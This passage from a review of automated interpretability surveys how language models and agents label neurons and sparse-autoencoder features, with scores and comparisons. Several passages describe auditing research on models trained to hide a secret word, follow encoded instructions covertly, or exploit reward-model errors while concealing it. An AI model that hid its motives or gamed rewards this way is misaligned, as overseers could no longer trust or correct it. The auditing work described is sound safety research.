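If these figures are accurate, a perfect explainer would raise the share of well-explained features only to between 53% and 56%. But each expert made the final diagnosis for only about 100 features, and a small classifier trained on the experts' decisions diagnosed the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the diagnoses against a reference set of 233 features. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29, on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common categories equally.

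The experts themselves attributed a larger share of the failures to the explainers. Excluding arbitrary splits, they attributed 20 failures to missed patterns and 61 to incoherent features, so the explainers were responsible for about a quarter. This sample isn't representative either, because the system was designed to send the experts ambiguous cases.

"No coherent pattern" also means only that the expert could not find one in 20 examples. One expert rejected the label "missing" because few of the feature's examples seemed to match, then accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Some apparently incoherent features may have patterns that are harder to see than this one, and others may be output features, which Kim and colleagues did not separate out. A stronger explainer might recover some of them, so 56% isn't a firm ceiling.

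### Larger subject models

Bills and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. They suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons did decline with depth.

Later work has not found the same effect of depth. For SAE features of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. Puri and colleagues tested neurons in four of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and clarity was 0.60 in layer 3, 0.44 in layer 12, 0.67 in layer 20 and 0.59 in layer 25. They had tuned their prompts on layer 20, which may explain why it scored highest, but the low score in layer 12 doesn't fit a steady decline with depth.

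Another possibility is that larger models have neurons that are harder for any reader to describe. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* measured how interpretable people found nine image networks in a large psychophysics experiment. People found GoogLeNet, then about ten years old, more interpretable than the other eight, which were much more recent. No language model wrote labels, so a weak explainer cannot be the cause. However, the networks differed in more than size.

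Label quality also depends heavily on the unit being labelled. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, alternating between labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit its label better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The subject and explainer were the same in both cases, so the neurons' low scores were not due to GPT-4's ability. However, the search optimised for high scores, so it may have found only the parts of the layer's representations that are easy to explain.

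SAE features give similar evidence from a much larger model. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to label 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, then to predict activations from those labels. The features scored significantly higher. When the researchers examined 50 of each by hand, they found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. But neuron scores do not always fall with model size. Choi and colleagues' neuron labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high simulation scores, although Puri and colleagues found that many had low purity.

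There is little evidence on whether SAE features also become harder to label as the subject grows. EleutherAI got lower scores for features of Llama 3 8B than for features of GPT-2, and suggested that Llama's features might need more complex explanations or that its dictionary was too narrow relative to the model. Paulo and colleagues' 262,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B later scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for their widest Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The two studies used different dictionaries and subject models, so the gap can't be attributed to width alone. Still, the higher scores make it less likely that an 8B model's features are generally too complex to label.

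### Wider dictionaries

Studies disagree about whether features from wider dictionaries are easier to label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes interpretability scores as rising with width, and Paulo and colleagues' results agree. Puri and colleagues found the opposite, both with their own labels and with Neuronpedia's.

| Study and measure | 16,000 features | Wider dictionary |
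|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.76 (131,000 features) |
| Paulo and colleagues, detection | 0.70 | 0.74 (131,000 features) |
| Puri and colleagues, clarity | 0.57 | 0.46 (65,000 features) |
| Puri and colleagues, responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.71 (65,000 features) |
| Puri and colleagues, purity | 0.69 | 0.66 (65,000 features) |
| Neuronpedia's labels, clarity | 0.43 | 0.29 (65,000 features) |

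Feature splitting can produce both a high detection score and low clarity. Suppose a wide dictionary has eleven San Francisco features, each active on a different eleventh of the texts about the city, and the explainer labels one of them "San Francisco". On detection, the scorer accepts every activating snippet and rejects nearly every random one, so the label scores close to 1. To measure clarity, the evaluator writes texts about San Francisco, and only one in eleven activates the feature. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is about 0.55 and the clarity about 0.09. Paulo and colleagues warn that scores based mainly on activating text become less precise as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

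Puri and colleagues likewise suggest that finer features make it harder for the explainer to state the exact concept. They found many SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, which they attribute to nearly correct labels. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts with the expression contain the word, but a text written about belts probably won't activate the feature. They found this pattern by comparing SAE features with neurons, so it doesn't by itself show that nearly correct labels are more common in wide dictionaries.

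Their wider dictionary was less sparse, which may also have contributed to the fall in clarity. The 65,000-feature dictionary had about 114 active features per token, and the 16,000-feature one had about 71. Paulo and colleagues' two dictionaries were closer in sparsity, averaging roughly 30 to 70 active features per token in nearly every layer.

A better explainer can correct the label "belt" to "under someone's belt", but it may not help when the split between features is arbitrary, as with the feature for words starting with L that misses "lion". Kim and colleagues describe a similar pair: one feature activates on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other on "state". At most 57 of the 16,384 features in their dictionary were cases like this, but the dictionary was narrow.

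### Does each unit stay simple?

If each unit remains simple as models grow, any explainer above a fixed level of ability can label the units of any model, and only the number of labels increases. The main argument for units staying simple is that a network builds complicated functions out of simple steps. If every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below, a neuron in layer 6 depends on up to $2^6 = 64$ inputs, and one in layer 32 on up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. The layer 32 neuron may be vastly more complicated when described in terms of the network's inputs, but it is as simple as any other neuron when described in terms of layer 31.

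The standard pipeline, however, shows the explainer text rather than the labels of the layer below, so the explainer has to find a description from scratch. Paulo and colleagues argue that the explainer must approximate the subject's computation, and their argument applies directly to this kind of labelling. Describing each layer in terms of the one below would avoid that problem, but real neurons have thousands of inputs, not two, and labels are imperfect, so each step would lose information. If each step preserved 95% of the relevant information and the losses were independent, only 19% would remain after 32 steps.

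Suppose a model that is very good at mathematics has a feature that activates when a proof relies on a false lemma. The correct label is short, but an explainer that cannot identify false lemmas would not find what the activating passages have in common. A scorer with the same limitation could not use the correct label to predict the activations, so it would give that label a low score. The feature might be easier to describe by its effect on the model's output, for example if it makes the model more likely to write "but this step fails".

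Training may also affect how complicated the units are. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that training larger and sparser models, in which most weights are zero, produced increasingly capable models with increasingly simple circuits. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity made the circuits simpler but reduced capability. Simplicity was measured by the size of the smallest circuit that could still perform a task, which isn't the same as how easily a unit can be labelled. Still, the result is evidence that a more capable model need not be more complicated in every part.

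### An experiment to settle it

An experiment would need to vary the explainer and the subject together. Let $Q(e, s)$ be the average label quality when explainer $e$ labels subject $s$, and let

$$\Delta(s) = Q(e_{\text{strong}}, s) - Q(e_{\text{weak}}, s)$$

be the advantage of a strong explainer over a weaker but competent one. If a fixed level of ability is enough, and both explainers have it, $\Delta(s)$ should stay near zero for every subject. If more capable subjects require more capable explainers, $\Delta(s)$ should grow with the subject's ability. A fall in $Q$ alone would not distinguish the two. If larger subjects simply have more incoherent units, both explainers will do worse on them and $\Delta(s)$ need not change. The fall that Bills and colleagues observed is compatible with either explanation.

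The subjects should come from one family, with dictionaries of comparable sparsity, and the test snippets should include hard negatives. The scorer should be the same throughout and at least as capable as the strongest subject, or it might give low scores to correct labels for the most sophisticated features. The most informative features would be those active on tasks that the subject can do and the weaker explainer cannot. An average over all features could hide a large effect on these, because even a very capable model probably has many features for ordinary words and punctuation.

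In most existing studies, the explainer was far more capable than the subject. For example, GPT-4 labelled GPT-2, and Llama 70B labelled models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A few tests used explainers about the same size as the subject or smaller, such as Llama 3.2 1B on Gemma 2 2B. These explainers scored lowest, but the 1B model also struggled with the answer format, which shows that it was bad at the task in general. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to label Claude 3 Sonnet, which is closer to it in ability, but they tested only one explainer, so their study gives no value for $\Delta$.

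When a lab labels the features of its most capable model, that model may also be its best explainer. This would be an advantage if models have special access to their own workings, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides some support. Among the trained explainers it tested on features of Gemma 2 9B, the best were Gemma 2 9B itself and its instruction-tuned version, and Llama 3.1 8B was significantly worse. An explainer that resembles the subject may therefore be better than its general ability would suggest. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a result against the hypothesis. Models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

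## Models trained to write labels

A lab that wants better labels can train a small model only to write labels, instead of paying for a larger general-purpose explainer. The earliest of these models read example texts, like the explainers described so far. Newer ones read a feature's direction, so they don't need example texts. A method from 2026 describes a model's whole internal state without using a dictionary.

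### Best-of-k sampling and distillation

A general explainer's labels for the same neuron can differ widely in quality. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five labels for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that seems to respond to the letters "ab". One, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", got a simulation score of 0.01. Another mentioned capital letters, especially A and B, and scored 0.28. The best label listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. Best-of-$k$ sampling means writing $k$ candidate labels and keeping the one with the highest score.

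Sampling only helps if the candidates differ, so each prompt contained a different selection of 10 to 20 snippets and a worked example drawn at random from a pool. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding more worked examples lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidates too similar. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because extra examples lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one label.

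Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scorer to rank the candidates with little compute. They lacked accurate labels, the ideal training data, so they first trained a preliminary scorer on randomly chosen candidates. They used it to find the best candidates for 2,000 more neurons, then trained the final scorer on those.

Averaged over 2,000 neurons, the best candidate's score followed a power law with a ceiling, which we can write as

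$$s(k) = s_\infty - b\,k^{-c}$$

where $s_\infty$ is the ceiling and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. A curve fitted to values of $k$ up to 25 correctly predicted the scores up to 50. Returns diminish quickly on such a curve. If $c$ were ½, for example, going from one candidate to four would halve the distance to the ceiling, and halving it again would take sixteen.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, a form of distillation. With 50 candidate labels per neuron, the fine-tuned explainer scored as well as the original would have with 150, and the fitted ceiling on its scores was higher. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the fine-tuned explainer's labels for 8,000 neurons. By the scorer's measure, it did slightly better than the explainer it learned from.

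On 100 neurons, labels from the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini also scored higher than a human expert's, averaging 0.61 against 0.55 on fresh text and scoring higher on 75 of the neurons. But the scorer had been trained on labels from a similar explainer, so it may have been better at interpreting that style of label. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the model's labels scored higher on 65 neurons. The advantage is therefore probably real but small. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert about three, so the result is stronger evidence that sampling helps than that the model understands neurons better.

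Choosing labels by score also amplifies the score's flaws. The scorer ranked candidates on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, which does little to penalise broad labels. Picking the best of 25 candidates this way may therefore favour overly broad labels, and distillation would then teach the explainer to write them. This could be one reason many of the published labels had low purity when Puri and colleagues tested them. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned scorer may also learn to reward labels that people find harder to interpret. Ordinary overfitting was a smaller problem, since scores on fresh text were only 0.04 lower on average.

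### Reading a vector instead of texts

A feature's direction is a vector in the subject model's residual stream. If the explainer is a copy of the subject, its residual stream has the same dimensions and, at least before training, represents concepts in much the same way. Researchers can therefore insert the direction into the explainer as if it were one of the explainer's internal states, and prompt the explainer to describe what the direction means.

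Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about vectors of this kind. The prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each vector, and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone. After the explainer's second layer, they add the vector $v$ to the placeholder's residual-stream vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

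The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions in the subject's system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the task was to give the words just before or after the point where the vector came from. Researchers can generate examples of this last kind from any text without writing labels.

The main tests used models fine-tuned to hide something. In one, the subject model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another, the subject follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. They worked on the fine-tuned models without further training, even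 though they had been trained only on the original models' activations.

Activation oracles do less well at labelling features. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature labels to the training set but left them out because the results were mixed. The oracles also often make mistakes, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

### Learning from labels and from activations

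*SAEExplainer* applies the same injection method to single SAE features. Its explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the subject, and all it receives about a feature is the decoder direction. The explainer first learns to reproduce the labels on Neuronpedia. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand other features, and another model writes four texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation in the subject across those four texts.

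For each feature, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is usually the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so it tends to be plausible but wrong. Training on these pairs makes the explainer more likely to produce the preferred labels and less likely to produce the rejected ones. A second round repeats the process with the improved explainer. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the initial label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. The final label mentioned the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, including cancellations and the ships' eventual fates, and all of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly.

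The table shows averages over six layers from three subject models, using 300 features per layer that the explainer had not seen in training. Generative accuracy is the percentage of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half its known maximum. The input and output tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Source of the label | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
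|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 23.4 | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

An explainer with between 8 and 27 billion parameters beat two leading models of 2025, although it had learned from GPT-4o mini's labels. Training raised generative accuracy 21 points above that of the GPT-4o mini labels, while switching to GPT-5, a stronger general explainer, raised it by only 13 points.

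The generative accuracy column is the least informative because that measure is nearly the same as the training reward. Both favour narrow labels. For the "stop" feature from earlier, the overly narrow label "stop after don't" would get a perfect score, because every sentence written from it activates the feature. In one experiment, more candidates per feature raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score. The five-point lead on the output test is better evidence because training did not reward performance on that test.

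For the smaller dictionaries, the method used most of the features for training. With Gemma 2 9B, it used 10,000 existing labels and 5,000 further features out of 16,384, leaving fewer than 1,400 unseen. In such cases, the method improves the labels but doesn't reduce the number needed from other sources. The same training set would be a tiny fraction of a dictionary of 34 million features, but *SAEExplainer* doesn't test any dictionary near that size. It also doesn't test transfer to other dictionaries or to explainers whose architecture differs from the subject model's.

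### Transfer to other dictionaries and models

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) tests both kinds of transfer with Gemma 3 models. It injects a feature's direction into the explainer at the layer the feature's SAE was trained on, freezes the explainer up to that layer, and trains the later layers to produce the feature's label. It measures how often a judge model finds that the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. The judge is lenient and accepts a label that is broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's.

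Reference labels of this kind are often poor. Meng and colleagues examined 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest activating texts had no coherent pattern, and for 22 of the other 45, the existing label was wrong. The remaining 23 features (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. Meng and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter the labels for training and testing, so their results apply only to features that are fairly easy to label from text.

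With 1,500 training labels, the 27B explainer's labels agreed with the reference for 36% of ordinary test features, up from under 2% without training. With 48,000 training labels, agreement reached 52%. Some of the labels that disagreed were better than the reference. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer's was "forever", the most strongly activating word in every example.

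The table gives the percentage agreement for ordinary test features and for those that passed a stricter filter. The cross-model rows use the 27B explainer with an adapter, a single matrix that converts directions from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's. Training the adapter requires only unlabelled text.

| Features from | Explainer | Ordinary features | Strictly filtered features |
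|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, unseen dictionary | Gemma 3 27B | 64.4 | 65.9 |

The explainer did better on the unseen dictionary than on the one it had trained on, perhaps because the unseen one had fewer features (65,000). Some of these features may also be near-duplicates of training features, in which case the explainer could partly have been recalling labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* measured how well copying works on features of Llama 3.1 8B. Giving each new feature the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5 out of 100 for agreement with the reference, while a trained explainer scored 76.2, so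 the trained explainer was doing more than copying.

The cross-model rows also separate the effect of explainer size from that of subject size, which most studies do not do. Replacing the 1B explainer with the 27B one barely improved the labels for the 1B model's features, even though the larger explainer had twice as many training labels. The 27B explainer scored about three times as high on its own model's features. Most of the increase in score from 1B to 27B therefore seems to come from the features, their reference labels or the adapter, not from the explainer's ability. An imperfect adapter would make the larger explainer look worse than it is, as it may have done for the 4B model. Still, these results give no sign that coherent features become harder to label as the subject grows.

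### Describing a whole activation

Every method so far either labels units one at a time or answers a question that a researcher has thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs neither a dictionary nor a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer $V$ reads the subject's activation vector $h$ at one token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

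$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. In effect, the reconstructor is a scorer that predicts a whole vector instead of one unit's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

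This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone let the reconstructor recover 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. To check whether the models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

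On five tests where the researchers knew roughly what the activation should contain, descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the gains show that training made progress, but not that NLAs reveal anything new.

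In one auditing experiment, agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the reward models used to train assistants, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Agents with an SAE did not reliably do better than those without one. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, so better labels would not have helped. However, the NLA revealed this idea only when trained on a layer near the middle of the model, not on one two-thirds of the way through.

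The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make them less common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a false claim usually harmed the reconstruction less than removing a true one, but not consistently enough to test individual claims this way. These checks only cover statements about the text. Auditors most want statements about what the model believes, which nobody can check directly.

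Neuronpedia also uses the verbalizer to label SAE features, by giving it a feature's direction in place of an activation. Neuronpedia calls this method "super unscientific". The verbalizer was not trained on such inputs, because an activation is the sum of many features and a direction represents only one. A small informal test on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B avoided this problem by running the verbalizer on real activations from the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then summarised the descriptions in a label. These labels did no better than ordinary ones, and both scored close to chance. If the SAE dictionary in this test resembles the one that Meng and colleagues examined, most of the 40 features may have had no coherent pattern to find.

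### Does the explainer improve with the subject?

An explainer built from a copy of the subject model starts with the subject's concepts. If the subject can recognise a false lemma, as in the earlier example, the copy presumably can too. Each new subject can be copied in the same way to make a matching explainer.

The tests on Llama 3.1 8B's features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* give this idea some support. An explainer built from Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, while one built from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. But the 70B explainer needed a matrix to convert the 8B model's directions, and in that run the matrix started from random values. When the researchers first trained the matrix to align the two models' activations, the 70B explainer's score rose to 74.1, and its simulation score matched the 8B explainer's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026)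 argues that the self-explanation advantage comes from architecture, because a model already works in its own representation space and any other model has to learn a translation. On this view, models have no special insight into themselves, but a lab that uses a model to explain its own features still avoids having to train a translation.

Getting correct training labels is a harder problem. An explainer needs relatively few labels, and the 8B explainer reached 71% of its final agreement score with labels for 0.8% of the features. But those labels come from general explainers reading text, and if such explainers can't label the most sophisticated features, the training set will contain no correct examples of them. Rewards based on activations or reconstruction avoid this limit in principle, because they don't require anyone to know the right label. SAEExplainer improved greatly on the labels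 it first learned from, which suggests that this can work in practice, though the model that wrote its test texts would still have to understand the label.

Training a new explainer for each subject is affordable. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100 GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. *SAEExplainer* reports times totaling 9 to 11 A100 hours per layer for its smaller subjects. That comes to under $20 at the price Transluce paid, plus the cost of the texts used for scoring. An NLA is more expensive. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU hours. But a lab doesn't have to repeat this training for every release, because NLAs, like activation oracles, seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

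The trained explainers differ widely in running cost. A model like Meng and colleagues' reads a short fixed prompt and writes at most 15 tokens. If each label takes about 70 tokens in all, a 27-billion-parameter explainer could label 34 million features for roughly $700 of A100 time, less than a quarter of the cost of using Luna. Checking the labels by detection would still require snippets and would cost far more than writing them. An NLA has no dictionary to label, but it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Each 10,000-token transcript therefore takes 5 million output tokens, or about $100 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price with a batch discount. Labeling 34 million features once with Fable would cost $250,000, enough to cover about 2,500 such transcripts with an NLA.

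A copy of the subject might also inherit its blind spots or its tendency to conceal things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. In their audit, they built the NLA from the audited model itself, which researchers had trained to hide its motive, and the motive still appeared in the descriptions. They suggest that NLA training favours honest reports because leaving something out makes the activation harder to reconstruct, but they have tested this on only one model trained to conceal a motive.

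## Agents that test a label by experiment

An agent is a language model with tools for running the subject model, so it can draft a label, test the draft on new texts and revise it. A trained explainer gets feedback on its labels only during training. In use, it writes each label in a single pass, as an ordinary explainer does, without testing it.

An agent usually starts with texts that activate the feature and drafts one or more hypotheses from them. It then writes texts that should activate the feature if a hypothesis is right, and near misses that should not. It runs both kinds through the subject model and revises the hypothesis to fit the activations. Some agents also steer the model to see how the feature affects its output. In a study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tested the feature on sentences about music videos and found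 that it responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

### From image models to language models

The approach comes from research on image models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, in which GPT-4V writes short Python programs to experiment on a neuron. The programs can look up the 15 real images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, or edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. To guard against confirmation bias, MAIA can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments.

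MAIA labelled 100 units in each of three image models. To test a label, GPT-4 chose prompts for images that should activate the unit and images that should not, and Rott Shaham and colleagues measured the unit's response to each image. MAIA's labels predicted these responses better than those of MILAN, an earlier one-pass method, and often as well as labels written by human experts using the same tools. The researchers still found that MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and to keep it from drawing conclusions from too few images.

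Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, point out that labels for SAE features tend to be too broad and fail to account for features that respond to several unrelated things. *SAGE* (November 2025) tries to correct both faults. GPT-5 reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes four hypotheses. It tests each one by writing a text and measuring the activation, then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different text. The final label combines all the accepted hypotheses. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the one-shot label described negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so it narrowed the label to "can't".

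*SAGE* compares its agent with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, using GPT-5 for both, on 120 randomly chosen features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy (how often sentences written from a label activate the feature) was 0.30 for the one-shot method and 0.59 for the agent. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in predictive accuracy is more informative, because the agent accepts a hypothesis when a text written from it activates the feature, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures.

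### Revision or just more attempts?

An agent that revises a label also produces more candidates to choose from. Choi and colleagues' best-of-$k$ results showed that choosing among candidates raises scores even without feedback. Two studies from 2026 do not separate the effect of revising a label from the effect of choosing among more candidates.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed *NeuronScope*, an agent that labels polysemantic neurons. GPT-4o writes a broad description of a neuron and splits it into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. GPT-4o then revises the label for each group over up to five rounds, writing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the best simulation score. The study covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of twelve layers from three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about five groups each, and those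 in the two smaller models had between two and three.

Revision raised the average correlation from 0.47 to 0.55, with gains of 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But the baseline was the same system without revision, so it had one candidate per group, while the full system had up to 40. A baseline with 40 independent candidates would have shown how much of the gain came from feedback. The groups can also overlap. One neuron's three labels cover the town name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and populated places anywhere in the world. The last label includes the other two.

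*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, from May 2026, describes a pair of agents. One of them, FeatureFinder, helps an investigator who has a topic in mind but no particular feature. It takes groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on one group than on the rest. A language model then screens the candidates strictly, and for Germanic languages it kept 30 of 753.

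FeatureExplainer tests a label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and on 12 controls, ranks it on seven measures, and revises it up to four times. For one feature of a Gemma 2 model, the one-shot label described knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, and the revised labels added that the text was informal French. When quite different labels do about equally well, the agent reports them all and flags the feature as polysemantic.

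A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original label was ranked against four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini's original labels ranked first more often than those from any single round of revision. Keeping the best of five labels still gives the agent a better label than a single attempt would, but five independent attempts might have done as well.

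### DAFI and the output side

Unlike these agents, DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (September 2026), ranks labels by how well they describe a feature's effect on the output. It writes one label for what activates the feature, one for what the feature promotes, and one for how the two are connected.

To score the input label, a language model writes texts that fit it and boundary texts that narrowly miss it. If $A$ is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of boundary texts that do not, the score is their harmonic mean:

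$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

To score the output label, DAFI steers the model and records the change $\Delta_v$ in each token's logit. A judge model then decides which tokens the label covers ($a_v = 1$) and which it does not ($a_v = 0$):

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta_v - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}$$

Here $T^+$ contains the 30 tokens with the largest increases and $T^-$ the 30 with the largest decreases. A vague label covers tokens in both sets and loses points for those in $T^-$. The judge also rates the third label from 1 to 5. A feature passes if $A$ and $B$ are both at least 0.8, $S_{\text{out}}$ is at least 0.5, and the rating is at least 4.

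DAFI's experiments can find activating inputs that a search through ordinary text would probably miss. One feature of Gemma-2-2B stayed inactive when DAFI tested each token in the vocabulary by itself. When DAFI put the word "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's average input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the agent from *SAGE*. Its average output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange, the one-shot method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. These measures favour DAFI because it revises its labels until they pass the same measures. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, worked toward the same targets on 25 features. It got a higher input score than DAFI (94.0%) and a lower output score (54.8%), but used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million.

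*From Input to Output* also reports that DAFI did better when it started with notes on what had worked for 120 other features. On the same 50 features, ten from each of five layers, the share passing every test rose from 58.0% (29 features) without notes to 92.0% (46 features) with them. The average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. All these figures are for DAFI, so they don't compare an agent with one-shot labels.

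The closest thing to a comparison with one-shot labeling is between DAFI's first drafts and its final labels for 250 features. The first drafts passed every test for 20 features (8%), and the final labels did so for 200 (80%). The average output score improved more, rising from 32.5% to 69.5%, while the input score rose from 83.3% to 93.3%.

Luck explains only part of this rise. It contributes because DAFI stops as soon as a label passes and otherwise keeps its best attempt. But DAFI finished 145 features within two rounds of revision, and only 50 features failed overall, so at least 95 of those 145 (38% of all features) passed. If a first draft and two revisions each had an independent 8% chance of passing, only 22% of features would pass.

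For 215 of the features, DAFI had good labels for both input and output, and the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. One feature, for example, responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

### An agent that did no better

Parkhamchuk and Payne worked in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard one-shot pipeline, and examined its labels for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 of the labels (38%) inadequate:

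- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input of what seemed to be an output feature.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were hard to read. One used 89 words where 14 would have done.

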